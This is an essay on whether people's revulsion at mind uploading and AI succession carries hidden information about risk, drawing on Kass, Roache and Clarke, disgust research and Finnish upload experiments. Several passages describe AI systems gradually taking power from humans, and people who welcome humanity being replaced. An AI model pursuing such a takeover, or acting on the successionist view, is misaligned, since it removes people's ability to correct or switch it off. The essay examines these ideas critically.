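# Whether revulsion at uploading and AI succession is a sign of real risks

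## The claim that revulsion at being replaced carries hidden information

Uploading means reproducing a person's mind on a computer by scanning or replacing the brain. AI succession means AI systems replacing humanity as the main holders of power or the main bearers of value, with or without human extinction. Many people feel revulsion when they first hear of either future, and often they cannot say what is wrong with it. Some philosophers treat such reactions as a kind of knowledge that people cannot yet put into words, while others treat them as a reflex against anything strange.

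A woman with an incurable illness might agree to a scan-and-copy upload. Technicians would preserve her brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice, which would destroy the brain. A computer would then run a model of the whole network of neurons. The model would have her memories, call her husband by his nickname and report having woken from an ordinary sleep. In a gradual upload, surgeons would instead replace her neurons with artificial ones, a few at a time, while she stayed awake and talking. Both procedures remain hypothetical for human brains.

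For succession, suppose that over a century people pass one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better. Firms, courts and finally governments run without human staff. Nobody attacks anybody, and people live comfortably but have fewer and fewer children. The last of them dies of old age, while an AI civilisation continues doing science and spreads to other stars. In a milder version, which commentators in 2026 usually call "handover", humans survive in comfort but no longer control anything. This still counts as succession because power has passed from humans to AI systems.

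### Who welcomes succession, and who recoils

Some people find the second story attractive. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel reported from an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, devoted the event to the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

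Faggella argues that consciousness, by which he means the ability to have experiences and to matter morally, may be the scarcest and most valuable thing there is. Humans carry it now, as a torch carries a flame. If AI could carry it much further, and generate kinds of bliss that no human could imagine, he argues, then insisting on human carriers would tie morality to "23 chromosomes". This argument requires successors that have experiences. A researcher from a large AI company, talking to Samuel over drinks afterwards, did not seem to require even that. He told her that human extinction would be acceptable because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

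It is hard to tell how many people think this way. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), written three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Ruxandra Teslo thinks successionism is neither popular nor common, but reports overhearing people call the disappearance of all humans acceptable if something better followed. Teslo's main example is Ginevra Davis's essay in Arena Magazine, *The Silicon Man*, which describes humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. Elon Musk had used the same image in 2014 to express a fear. By October 2026 he was presenting it as a possible success, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

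Handover has more supporters than extinction does and is debated more actively. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes it as mainstream among effective altruists, who have much influence in AI safety, and extremely unpopular with the public. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and researchers at the leading labs disavow the idea, but thinks they have no better plan.

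Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many technologists who want posthumans to supplant the human species reject AI successors. They want transformed versions of themselves to take over, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Someone could therefore welcome one of these futures, uploading or AI succession, and be repelled by the other, so a conclusion about revulsion at one may not apply to revulsion at the other.

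Samuel, a reporter, guesses that the average person would find the symposium's answers repugnant. The essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes the feeling more fully in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. Zhou felt it when reading Musk's remark about bootloaders, and again when reading a proposal by the blogger Scott Alexander to let a perfectly benevolent superintelligence arrange the universe as it saw fit. Both times Zhou thought, "I don't want this." Later in the essay Zhou gives reasons, including that every mind is a coalition of competing wills and that no single force deserves authority over all of them. Zhou also formally refuses, writing "I do not consent."

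Zhou's essay is useful here because the feeling came before the reasons. But Zhou had the same feeling at a conference talk whose slides Anthropic's model Claude had evidently written, and when a friend used Claude to set a world record for finishing a Pokémon game. Since a Pokémon record endangers nobody, either the feeling responds to something that the record and the end of human rule have in common, perhaps people ceasing to do things for themselves, or it has triggers unconnected with danger.

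### Kass's argument

The best-known defence of trusting this kind of feeling is *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay on cloning by the bioethicist Leon Kass (1998). It first appeared in *The New Republic* in June 1997, soon after the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep. Repugnance here means immediate revulsion at a practice, felt before any reason comes to mind.

Kass's central claim, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a 2009 post on Econlib, is that repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to ...". Kass makes this claim only for "crucial cases", a qualifier that Commonweal includes and Caplan's extract omits. He supports it with the examples of incest between a father and a consenting daughter, sex with animals, the mutilation of a corpse, cannibalism, rape and murder. Kass thinks that no one can give an argument fully adequate to the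 horror of these acts, and that this failure casts no doubt on the horror. He is more suspicious of people who explain the wrongness of incest by the genetic risks of inbreeding alone. If Kass is right, a person who recoils from cloning and cannot say why has made no mistake so far. In a line that Inside Higher Ed quotes, he writes that we feel "immediately and without argument" the violation of things we rightfully hold dear.

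Kass also concedes that revulsion is "not an argument" and that "some of yesterday's repugnances are today calmly accepted", although "not always for the better". Caplan points out that "not always" implies people were sometimes right to let a repugnance go. In vitro fertilisation, which Kass himself opposed in the 1970s, is an awkward example for him. In a later interview carried by The Aquila Report, Kass said more modestly that repugnance is a "wake-up call" that something untoward is going on, and that it contains a "germ of insight".

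Kass shows that a feeling can be right even when the person who has it cannot defend it, but his examples don't establish that such feelings are usually right, because he chose them from acts his readers already condemn. Someone could use the same method to make inarticulate revulsion look foolish, by listing things that once disgusted people and turned out to be harmless. Most of Kass's examples also have obvious reasons behind them. Anyone can say that murder is wrong because it takes the victim's life. Nobody can give an argument as strong as the horror they feel, but that is different from having no argument at all. Consensual incest is his closest case to uploading, because the revulsion remains even when the obvious harms are absent.

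### Roache and Clarke's reply

Roache and Clarke's *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance* examines Kass's idea in the context of human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to raise people's capacities above the normal level. It describes a stalled debate. Writers such as Kass feel that enhancement violates something precious in human nature and ask others to honour that feeling, while their opponents ask what the precious thing is. Francis Fukuyama calls it "Factor X" and concedes that there is no simple answer to what it is. Kass sees the demand for an analysis as part of the problem.

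Roache and Clarke begin by defending intuitions, which they define, following the philosopher Neil Levy, as "spontaneous intellectual seemings". Peter Singer, who wants moral philosophers to discard intuitions altogether, had complained that the usual method treats them as data about what we ought to do. Roache and Clarke find this complaint odd because, on standard views in psychology, intuitions are information that evolved to guide decisions and that passes from non-conscious parts of the mind into consciousness. Intuitions are often faster than deliberate reasoning and under some conditions more accurate. Philosophers who pride themselves on argument also rely on them. For example, Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion depends on the reader's sense that nobody has a duty to spend nine months plugged into a stranger who needs their kidneys.

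They then accept half of Singer's point, agreeing that an intuition that works in one setting can mislead in another. Their example is again incest. The feeling against it plausibly comes from a heuristic, a quick rule that uses an easy cue in place of a hard judgement and is right often enough in its usual setting. This rule keeps people from having inbred children. Yet people still judge incest wrong when the cue is present but the couple are consenting adults who could not conceive.

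Roache and Clarke list some clues that an intuition is suspect. The judgement may be obviously false, inconsistent, hard to articulate or defend, or at odds with the person's more basic beliefs. They add a point from the conservative philosopher John Kekes, that intuitions are less reliable outside everyday moral situations. Intuitions about enhancement fit several of these descriptions, and both sides agree that enhancement is not an everyday matter.

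They also name two biases that probably distort the common fear of enhancement. One is the availability heuristic, which makes people judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind. *Brave New World* comes to mind easily (in June 2007 a Google search for the phrase returned about 21 million hits), whereas hardly anyone knows the transhumanists' picture of enhanced and unenhanced people living in harmony. The other is the affect heuristic, which makes people judge an outcome more likely if they find it undesirable.

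Roache and Clarke conclude that people should neither discard such intuitions nor simply obey them. They recommend reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting intuitions, principles and observations against one another until they fit together as well as possible. An intuition can serve as a guide until someone challenges it, after which anyone who relies on it has to support it. They revise Kass's slogan accordingly, saying there is "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance".

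The warning about unfamiliar cases applies more strongly to uploading and succession than to the drugs and cosmetic surgery that Roache and Clarke discuss, because no one has ever met an upload. The argument from the two biases is weaker. Roache and Clarke infer the biases from general research on judgement and did not measure them in people thinking about enhancement. Besides, both biases affect estimates of how likely a bad outcome is. A reader of Huxley may overrate the chance of a dystopia, and dislike of the dystopia may push the estimate higher, but neither effect explains where the dislike came from. The biases are therefore a good reason to distrust the predictions people offer in support of their revulsion, but a weaker reason to distrust the revulsion itself.

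Kass holds that a repugnance is not suspect just because people struggle to give a reason for it, while Roache and Clarke count that difficulty among the warning signs. Reflection alone will not settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how often revulsions that people cannot explain turn out to have a good reason behind them.

### The signal hypothesis and its rivals

Roache and Clarke would take a contested intuition seriously once someone had found a sound argument for it. By then, though, the argument is doing the work and the feeling has only prompted the search. A bolder claim is available, and it is the one that matters to anyone deciding how much weight to give the feeling before the arguments are in. Call it the signal hypothesis: repugnance at replacement is more likely where a real risk is present, even when the person cannot name the risk. In symbols,

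P(repugnance | risk) > P(repugnance | no risk).

If the inequality holds, then learning that someone feels repugnance should raise one's estimate of the risk, and the further apart the two probabilities are, the more it should rise. The feeling need not be right every time. Even Caplan, a critic of Kass's view, calls complete reliability a silly standard. But the hypothesis does require the feeling to track the risk to some degree. A feeling tracks a property if it appears when the property is present and disappears when the property is removed.

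Revulsion could provide new information only when the person who feels it can't name the risk. If a man recoils from uploading because he believes the copy would have no experiences, he can state that belief and others can examine it, and his revulsion adds nothing to the examination. For revulsion to provide new information, the danger would have to cause the feeling by some route that bypasses the person's explicit reasoning. The philosopher Bob Fischer's account of disgust as a heuristic describes one such route.

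One rival explanation is that the feeling is noise, meaning that it varies for reasons unrelated to the risk. People's reactions would depend on their mood, the wording of the story or what they had watched the night before, and the two probabilities in the inequality would be equal. Noise surely accounts for some of the differences between people. But it is a poor explanation of a reaction that most people share, because random influences should push people towards enthusiasm as often as towards horror. If the public does lean heavily one way, as Williams reports for handover, the reaction has a systematic cause.

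Widespread revulsion could come from bias, a systematic push from something irrelevant to the risk, such as unfamiliarity. Averaging over many people removes noise but not bias, so the fact that many people share the revulsion doesn't rule this out. Caplan proposes discounting repugnance when the thing is unfamiliar, when it involves the insides of the body, when other people egg us on, and when we would quickly get used to it. A scan that destroys the brain clearly meets the first two conditions, and the commentary of 2026 arguably meets the third. Nobody knows whether people would get used to uploads. One reader replied to Caplan that unfamiliarity might instead be a reason to trust revulsion, because revulsion at a familiar thing may be old prejudice, whereas people have had no time to form a prejudice about something new. The reader overlooks a general wariness of novelty, which needs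 no time to form.

Bias and signal can also coexist. A feeling that overreacts to everything strange may still react more strongly to strange things that are dangerous.

The remaining possibility is that the revulsion expresses a preference for humanity, which needs no hidden risk to justify it. Parents who would refuse to exchange their children for kinder and cleverer ones would do so because they want their own children, not because they have detected a flaw in the replacements. Zhou reasons this way when he writes that "humans are correct to put people first", and so does Samuel, who holds that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us".

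If the revulsion is only a wish for there to be human beings, it may deserve respect without being evidence of anything. Proof that the successors were conscious, happy and wise would give someone who feared empty machines a reason to relax, but it would be irrelevant to someone who wants there to be human beings. Faggella's torch argument would not persuade that person even if all its premises about AI experience were true. Someone who prefers humans may also make the mistake of inferring, from that preference alone, that AI systems feel nothing or that an upload is only an imitation of a person who has died.

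Evidence and preferences also enter a decision differently. If a million people dislike a possible future, each of them has an interest at stake, and a government that ignored them would wrong them even if that future were perfectly safe. But if their revulsion comes from a shared bias, the number of people who feel it adds no evidence that the future is dangerous.

Respect for a preference has limits. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, accused Musk in 2015 of "speciesism" for siding with humans against digital minds, and the charge has some force because people have also felt strong, sincere preferences for their own race. A preference deserves more weight if the people who hold it still endorse it after thinking it over, and less if satisfying it would seriously harm others, who might include conscious machines. Measuring how well the feeling detects danger would not settle these moral questions.

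Telling these explanations apart requires asking how a feeling could carry information that its owner cannot state, and finding out what people actually recoil from. It also requires judging on its merits each worry that the revulsion might reflect: that the successors would not be conscious, that an uploaded person has died, or that human values would slowly disappear. The last steps are to test whether the feeling weakens when a story removes those risks, and to compare the result with the record of past revulsions to decide how much weight to give the feeling.

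## How a feeling could carry information that its owner cannot state

People can recoil from a danger they cannot describe only if something has already connected the feeling with the danger. That could be natural selection, the person's own experience, or a custom whose original purpose has been forgotten. The psychologist Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, treats all three as learning by trial and error, and thinks they differ only in how long the learning takes and how the lesson reaches the individual. An animal born with a fear of its predators, for example, benefits from what happened to earlier animals, including those that died before they could reproduce. A feeling can also arise by substitution, when a person faced with a hard question about something new answers an easier question about something familiar.

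Each of these routes sometimes carries information, but it is much less clear that any could carry information about uploads or AI successors, because nobody has yet lived alongside either.

### Disgust as an inherited defence

The psychologist Nina Strohminger observes in *Disgust Talked About* (2014) that the things people find gross read like a health department's list of disease sources. These things include bodily fluids, decaying matter, scavengers and sick people, and the reaction is strongest where something might enter the body through an opening or a wound. People avoided rotten meat long before anyone had heard of bacteria, so their disgust carried information they could not have stated.

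Aversion to incest probably works similarly. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, but people can feel the aversion without knowing any genetics. A well-known explanation, which goes back to the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, is that people who grow up together in early childhood later feel little sexual interest in each other. A shared childhood is a good cue of kinship because children who grew up in the same household were usually siblings. But the aversion does not depend on the danger itself, so it persists when the couple cannot conceive, which is the case Roache and Clarke used against Kass.

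Inherited defences like these produce many false alarms, and it is good that they do. Suppose that refusing a piece of safe meat costs an animal *c* and that eating a contaminated piece costs it *L*. If the chance of contamination is *p*, refusing is the better policy whenever

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If an illness is 99 times as bad as a missed meal, the animal should refuse any meat with more than a 1% chance of being bad. Most of the meat it refuses near that threshold will be safe. Its disgust is still informative, because it occurs more often with bad meat than with good, but a single episode is weak evidence. The threshold also reflects the losses that ancestors faced. A dying woman who refuses an upload loses far more than a meal if the upload would really have been her.

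Scan-and-copy uploading can trigger evolved disgust because it involves opening the skull and slicing brain tissue. But that disgust evolved to prevent infection, which isn't what people who object to uploading are worried about. A gradual upload with clean artificial neurons should trigger less of it, and an AI civilisation almost none, since data centres don't rot or smell. If people recoil from AI succession as strongly as from the scan, disgust at disease can't be the whole explanation.

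Learning the facts does not stop such a reaction. Nautilus describes research by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues in which adults would not eat chocolate shaped like dog faeces. Greene makes the general point that the learning behind an intuition may be flexible even though the intuition itself is inflexible when it is used. People can overrule their horror, but they can't make it disappear. So revulsion that survives every reassurance is not by itself a sign of a hidden reason that the reassurances missed.

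### Kelly and Besong on whether disgust counts at all

The philosopher Daniel Kelly concludes from the history of disgust that it should have no weight in moral judgement. Besong sets out Kelly's two arguments in *Being Appropriately Disgusted* and then opposes them. Kelly first argues that disgust developed as a response to signs of poisons and parasites, and later became attached to social rules and ethnic boundaries without becoming sensitive to right and wrong. He also argues that disgust reacts too easily even to possible signs of poisons and parasites, so beliefs that rest on it are unreliable.

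Besong replies to Kelly that the origin of a trait does not fix its proper use. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, and people use their brains for philosophy although brains did not evolve for it. Besong also thinks the argument from origins would discredit too many beliefs. Disgust influences many moral beliefs in ways that nobody can detect by introspection. If that influence always made a belief unreliable, people would have to distrust all their moral beliefs, like someone who learns that scientists have secretly forged an unknown number of his memories.

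The reply about origins succeeds, but it shows only that disgust could have acquired a moral use. Besong's main example doesn't show that it has. A husband and wife enjoy a water-balloon fight, and later he disgusts her by throwing balloons filled with urine at her. Besong argues that her disgust helps justify the belief that he wronged her. It does, but mainly because her disgust is part of the harm and he could have foreseen it. We don't need her disgust to detect any further wrong. In the same way, a hospital that uploaded a man over his family's horrified objections would cause the family real distress, whether or not the man survived.

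Besong has a more useful answer to the problem that disgust is triggered too easily. Disgust can improve with training, as when children who have to try a food they find revolting gradually stop minding it. He therefore argues that a prudent person's revulsion deserves more trust than a careless person's, using prudence in the old sense of good practical judgement. But prudence is a habit acquired by practice, and someone with excellent judgement about money, medicine and children may have no practice with uploads.

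### Training needs cases and feedback

The most optimistic account of trained feeling comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. Many psychologists had described moral intuitions as fast, automatic, button-pushing responses. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues that the emotions belong to a flexible learning system. Researchers often model the simplest learning of this kind with the rule

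*V*(new) = *V*(old) + *α*(*r* − *V*(old)),

where *V* is how good or bad an option feels, *r* is how it turned out, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. After many outcomes, *V* sums up a history that the person may no longer remember. Without any outcomes it stays where it started, or else the person borrows a value from whatever the new option most resembles.

Greene retells Railton's central example, a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, yet she senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks with feeling and wins. She could not at first have said what was wrong, but her unease carried information because she had spent years watching juries and finding out when she had misread them.

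Greene says that to develop a good intuition, a person needs a representative set of cases to learn from and feedback that matches what they actually value. Whether the cases are representative depends on where the person will use the intuition. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may adequately prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean, but not to ice fish in Manitoba. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied experts whose intuitions work, jointly reached two similar conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have practiced for a long time with clear feedback.

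McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, apply these ideas to Kass. A trainee surgeon at first has to discount the disgust that each operation provokes, but it fades over time. If an experienced surgeon feels uneasy during an operation, the unease deserves attention, because the surgeon has seen how hundreds of operations turned out. McConnell and Kennett contrast this trained judgement with the instincts of a shark, which hunts well until it meets a baited hook and can't revise its instincts to tell bait from prey. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, they conclude that people should prefer intuition where experience and reflection have trained it, and reasoning where they have not. Nobody has intuitions trained specifically on a new technology, so revulsion at one may be a reason for caution but is not enough to end the discussion.

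A person cannot tell by introspection whether a feeling was well trained. McConnell and Kennett discuss Emily, a chemistry student invented by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Emily feels restless and sad, leaves her doctoral programme against her better judgement, and later understands that it never suited her. In McConnell and Kennett's altered version, her restlessness came from stereotypes about women that she had absorbed and now rejects. Emily would have felt the same in both versions on the day she quit.

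Neither uploading nor succession meets the conditions for good training. There are no cases to learn from, and the first upload would not help much. The running model would say that it had woken from an ordinary sleep whether the woman had survived or had died and left a perfect copy behind, so its report could not train anyone's feelings to tell the two apart. Reports from AI systems about their own experiences raise the same difficulty.

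Succession would have visible consequences, but people who saw that it had been a mistake might be unable to reverse it, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to learn from it. Partial handovers do give some feedback. For example, a company that lets an AI system set its prices learns within months whether profits have risen. But the company gets this feedback while it can still switch the system off, and the worst risks of succession begin after people lose that ability.

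This does not refute Railton, since his claim is about how emotion learns, not about any particular technology, but it does limit what his account can support. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to him and others, accepts that sophisticated learning systems produce moral intuitions, but denies that philosophers can therefore appeal to an intuition without giving reasons to trust it. A good reason to trust revulsion at uploading would be that someone had experienced relevant cases.

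### What a taboo can preserve

The person who has the feeling need not have experienced those cases. Some Amazonian peoples grate, rinse and rest bitter cassava for days before they eat it, which removes compounds that release cyanide. A cook can follow the procedure without knowing about the poison. Because the poisoning is often slow, a cook who skipped a step might never connect the mistake with the illness. Conservatives apply this reasoning to moral customs. Roache and Clarke describe their view that a society is like an organism whose parts depend on one another in ways people do not fully see, so interfering with one part can do grave and unforeseen damage to others.

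The argument works well for old practices that many societies have tried to live without. But no society has tried uploading, so a taboo on it cannot have survived because societies without the taboo died out. Cultures have stories instead. Waytz and Young (2019) note that many readers take *Frankenstein* as a warning against playing God, but the creature turns on its maker because Mary Shelley chose that plot.

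Cultural disgust might still respond to a general feature that old and new dangers share. In *The Good and the Gross* (2013), the philosopher Alexandra Plakias proposes that this feature is social contagion. Disgust at spoiled food protects people from infection. On her view, moral disgust similarly protects people from behaviour they regard as bad when being around it makes them more likely to do it too.

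AI succession looks like a good candidate for a risk that people could sense without being able to state it. If one firm gains an advantage by letting AI systems make its decisions, its rivals have a strong reason to copy it, and governments may follow. A feeling that helped people recognize such practices early would be valuable.

Fischer argues in *Disgust as Heuristic* that disgust does not track contagious behaviour that people disapprove of. If it did, people would feel disgust whenever they met such behaviour. Yet hardly anyone is disgusted when people leave tips off their tax returns, take office supplies home or pass on gossip they had promised to keep secret, even though others disapprove of these habits and pick them up. The weaker claim that disgusting behaviour tends to be contagious is no easier to defend, since news reports of bestiality don't lead to more bestiality.

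Plakias could answer that such behaviour would spread if disgust were not holding it back. Fischer then brings up Armin Meiwes, a German computer technician who in 2001 advertised online for a man willing to be killed and eaten, and found one. It is hard to believe that this practice would spread even among people incapable of disgust, because each case would kill one participant and give everyone else ample reason to imprison the other.

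Fischer also doubts that contagion would be the right thing to detect. A brutal murder is wrong because of what the killer does to the victim, whether or not anyone imitates it. Likewise, the spread of succession from firm to firm would be alarming only if succession were bad on other grounds. Plakias herself treats whether a behaviour is bad as a question for ethics. So even if she were right about disgust, people could learn from it only that a practice was likely to spread, not whether it was bad.

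Fischer replaces contagion with a rule that disgust leads people to apply without noticing: "if x is disgusting, and we wouldn't do x, then x is morally wrong". Both conditions have to hold. Cleaning toilets is disgusting, but nobody condemns it because members of the community do it every day. People can use the rule without knowing why it works, just as a speaker can take crossed arms as a sign that a listener has closed his mind.

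"We" in the rule means the community of the person applying it. Disgust is then evidence that an act breaks one of that community's important norms, but not evidence that the norm deserves respect. Fischer thinks this explains why Kass and his critics talked past each other about cloning. Kass's revulsion drew on conservative norms about sex and the family that his critics did not share.

This is awkward for uploading and succession, because the guests at Faggella's symposium and a group of Kass's admirers could consult their feelings and get opposite answers, and both groups would be right about their own norms. Also, "we wouldn't do x" is only a guess when nobody has had the chance to do it. Most people who say they would never upload have not had to make that choice while dying, with uploading available.

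But a sign that a norm has been broken may still be informative, because some norms have excellent reasons behind them. Fischer allows people to presume that such reasons exist until repeated questioning fails to find any, and he thinks the trustworthiness of disgust has to be judged separately in each domain. For uploading, the relevant norm is presumably the one against killing patients, which exists to protect their lives. That norm applies to a scan-and-copy upload if the woman dies in the process, and whether she does is the point in dispute.

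### Answering an easier question

People can substitute an easy question for a hard one without any past experience of the thing they are judging. A person asked whether an upload would be the same woman may consider whether the doctors are playing God, and use that answer for the original question. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that much of everyday morality consists of simple rules that usually make sense but give wrong answers in unusual cases, and he describes aversion to playing God as one of these rules. Waytz and Young find the same aversion throughout people's opposition to science and technology.

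An experiment that Sunstein discusses shows how a sound rule can mislead people. Participants chose between two equally priced cars. In the first, the driver had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. In the second, the chance was 1%, plus a one in 10,000 chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. More than two-thirds chose the first car, although it was more dangerous. Sunstein argues that people have a rule against rewarding betrayal, which makes sense for babysitters and security guards, and that they misapplied it to a safety device, which cannot be disloyal.

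An AI system built to serve people that then displaced them would trigger the same rule, and this might not be a mistake. Distrusting a dishonest guard makes sense because he has his own aims and may steal again. An AI system that pursues goals is more like the guard than the airbag, so some of what people have learned about betrayal would apply to it. A brain scanner that destroys what it was supposed to save is more like the airbag.

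The availability and affect heuristics, which Roache and Clarke blamed for inflated predictions of dystopia, could produce much the same revulsion with no information in it. Suppose someone hears about AI succession and first thinks of a film in which robots hunt the last humans. Because the scene is vivid and horrible, the outcome seems likely, which adds to the dread. The film can also cause the original dislike, which the two heuristics alone don't explain. Sunstein reads part of Kass's essay this way. Mass-produced look-alikes and "Frankensteinian" hubris come readily to mind and take the place of an assessment of cloning.

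Dread learned from films carries no information about what AI successors would be like. Screenwriters might well write the same films whether successors would be conscious and kind or ruthless and not conscious, because a good villain sells tickets either way and nobody has met a successor yet. Audiences would then feel the same dread in both cases, and the two probabilities in the signal hypothesis would be equal. A story can be more informative if its author reasoned well about how real AI systems work, but then other people can examine the reasoning directly and no longer need the feeling.

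### Lessons from death, impostors and conquest

A stronger defence of the revulsion than any appeal to taboos or films is that it may generalise from experience. No one has encountered an upload or an AI successor, but people have encountered death, impostors, conquest and displacement, and these may have shaped the feeling. Feelings often generalise successfully. For example, people condemn a single, carefully protected sexual encounter between an adult brother and sister even when they cannot say why. Railton suggests they sense that it is reckless, like playing Russian roulette with a relationship. They can sense this without any experience of incest, because they know how sex can change the way people feel about each other.

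A lesson from old cases carries over to a new one only if the new case has the features that made the old ones bad. Experience can't show which features make death bad, because in almost every death anyone has witnessed, the body stopped working, the memories were lost and the person was gone. In dementia, memories go while the body lives, but no one's memories have ever stayed in use after their brain was destroyed. If one person is horrified by the destruction of the brain and another by the loss of the mind, they would have reacted alike at almost every deathbed. They would disagree for the first time about uploading, and nothing in their past experience could show which of them was right.

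The lesson about impostors does not fit uploads well. An impostor who claims a dead man's house has a life and aims of his own, and pretends to be the dead man for gain. An accurate upload would sincerely believe it was the person it was copied from, even if it were wrong. Wariness of mimics fits AI successors better, because an AI system that learned from human text could sound like a person without having lived as one. But nobody has ever confirmed that a fluent speaker lacked conscious experience, so people have had no feedback on the most important question, which is whether such a system has any.

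Conquest is the most promising case. The conquered often suffered because they could no longer protect their own interests and had to rely on the goodwill of people who had other plans. That dependence would have been just as dangerous if the conquerors had been AI systems. There have also been many conquests, and their results are on record. A feeling shaped by that history, through inheritance, family memory or schooling, could therefore carry information about AI systems that take power from humans.

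Such a feeling might still respond to the wrong cues. Conquest usually came with armies, strangers and sudden loss. The gradual succession described earlier, in which people hand over one decision after another, has none of these. Revulsion shaped by conquest should be strong at the sight of a robot army and weak when people hand over decisions gradually, even if both end with humans unable to take anything back. In the gradual case, people are therefore more likely to feel too little alarm than too much.

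People have also learned from the same history to fear outsiders who meant no harm. Greene considers moral intuitions fairly good at managing cooperation within a group but unreliable in conflicts between groups, partly because each group trains its members to favour its own side. Revulsion at AI successors could come from a sound fear of losing power or from an old hostility to outsiders. Letting humans keep a working veto should ease the revulsion if it is mainly about power, but should make little difference if it is mainly hostility.

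## Finding out what people recoil from

Testing whether a human veto eases revulsion at AI successors requires a measure of revulsion. Researchers in this area have mostly asked people instead whether uploading is morally acceptable, whether AI is dangerous and whether governments should restrain it. A person could answer no to the first question and yes to the other two without feeling any revulsion.

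Worry is the thought that something may go wrong, and people can worry about an operation they very much want. Fear is stronger, but it also concerns an expected harm and usually fades once that harm becomes unlikely. Revulsion is a reaction to the practice itself. Someone revolted by uploading wants to avoid it, or wants nobody to do it, before thinking about what might go wrong. The signal hypothesis concerns revulsion, because people who are worried or afraid can usually name the danger.

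### A scientist uploads himself

The most detailed evidence on uploading comes from a research group at the University of Helsinki. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants. The group ran a pilot study of 268 Americans recruited online, then two experiments with visitors to a public library near Helsinki (160 people in Study 1 and 221 in Study 2), and finally an online survey of 303 Finnish students.

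All the participants read a version of the same story, adapted from a thought experiment by the roboticist Hans Moravec. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) prints the version used in a follow-up. In 2050 a neuroscientist named Henry Willington injects himself with a swarm of cell-sized machines. Each machine studies a brain cell while a computer builds a simulation of it. The machine then replaces the cell and passes signals between the simulation and the neighbouring cells. Once the computer is simulating the whole brain, it disconnects from the machines. Henry's body drops to the ground, and he wakes up as a program.

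Henry's upload is gradual, but it ends like a scan-and-copy upload, with his brain dead and his mind, if it is his, running somewhere else. The studies therefore can't show which of the two procedures bothers people more.

After reading the story, participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate nine or ten statements and questions about the scientist, such as how acceptable his decision was, whether the law should forbid it and whether he deserved punishment. The researchers averaged the answers into a single score for approval or disapproval. In the version of the scale printed in 2021, only the items about whether the decision was appalling and whether it made the reader angry come close to measuring revulsion. The rest measure moral and legal judgement.

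The 2021 story also gives readers an ordinary reason to disapprove. Henry skips the permits for human experiments because they would take too long. A reader who thinks scientists should obey research rules could want him punished without minding uploading.

Laakasuo and colleagues asked separately how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions seemed. The average answer was 2.9 out of 7 in the American pilot and 2.7 in Study 2, both well below the midpoint of 4. Answers varied a good deal, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.8. Together, the averages and spreads imply that some participants, but fewer than half, chose 5 or higher.

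Strong disgust at this story was a minority reaction. That doesn't fit well with the idea that nearly everyone recoils from uploading, although the participants were volunteers and, as the researchers say, probably more curious and open-minded than average. The story also presents uploading at its best, since the simulation is perfect, Henry chose the procedure himself, and he wakes up. If revulsion tracks risk and readers believed all this, they should have felt little revulsion. So a defender of the signal hypothesis and someone who doubts that people feel much revulsion would both have predicted mild disgust.

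### Changing the story made no detectable difference

In Study 1, some readers learned that the scientist had uploaded his mind to a computer, others to an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The researchers thought people might accept the android and the chimpanzee more readily because these are more like humans. They detected no difference in approval and concluded that people object to the transfer itself.

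Study 2 replaced the injection with a capsule, in case the needle had caused the disgust, and varied two other details. The scientist's brain activity stopped in every story, but his heart stopped in only half of them. Independently of this, half the stories described how he felt after the transfer. Neither detail detectably affected approval.

How much these results can show depends on how large an effect the studies could have found. Psychologists often express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation:

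*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *SD*.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In Study 2, about 110 people read each version of a given detail, so the standard error of *d* is about √(1/110 + 1/111), or 0.135. A study has a four in five chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 times the standard error, here a *d* of 0.38. Study 2 had about a two in three chance of missing a true effect of 0.2. In the 2021 sample, the standard deviation of the approval scores was about 1.4 points, so a *d* of 0.38 would be roughly half a point on the seven-point scale.

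The results do rule out large effects. The test statistic was below 1 for both details, so the observed *d* was below 0.135 and a 95% confidence interval would not extend beyond about 0.4 in either direction. Study 1 was less sensitive because only 40 people read about each destination. A difference between any two destinations would have to be about *d* = 0.63 for the study to have the same four in five chance of detecting it.

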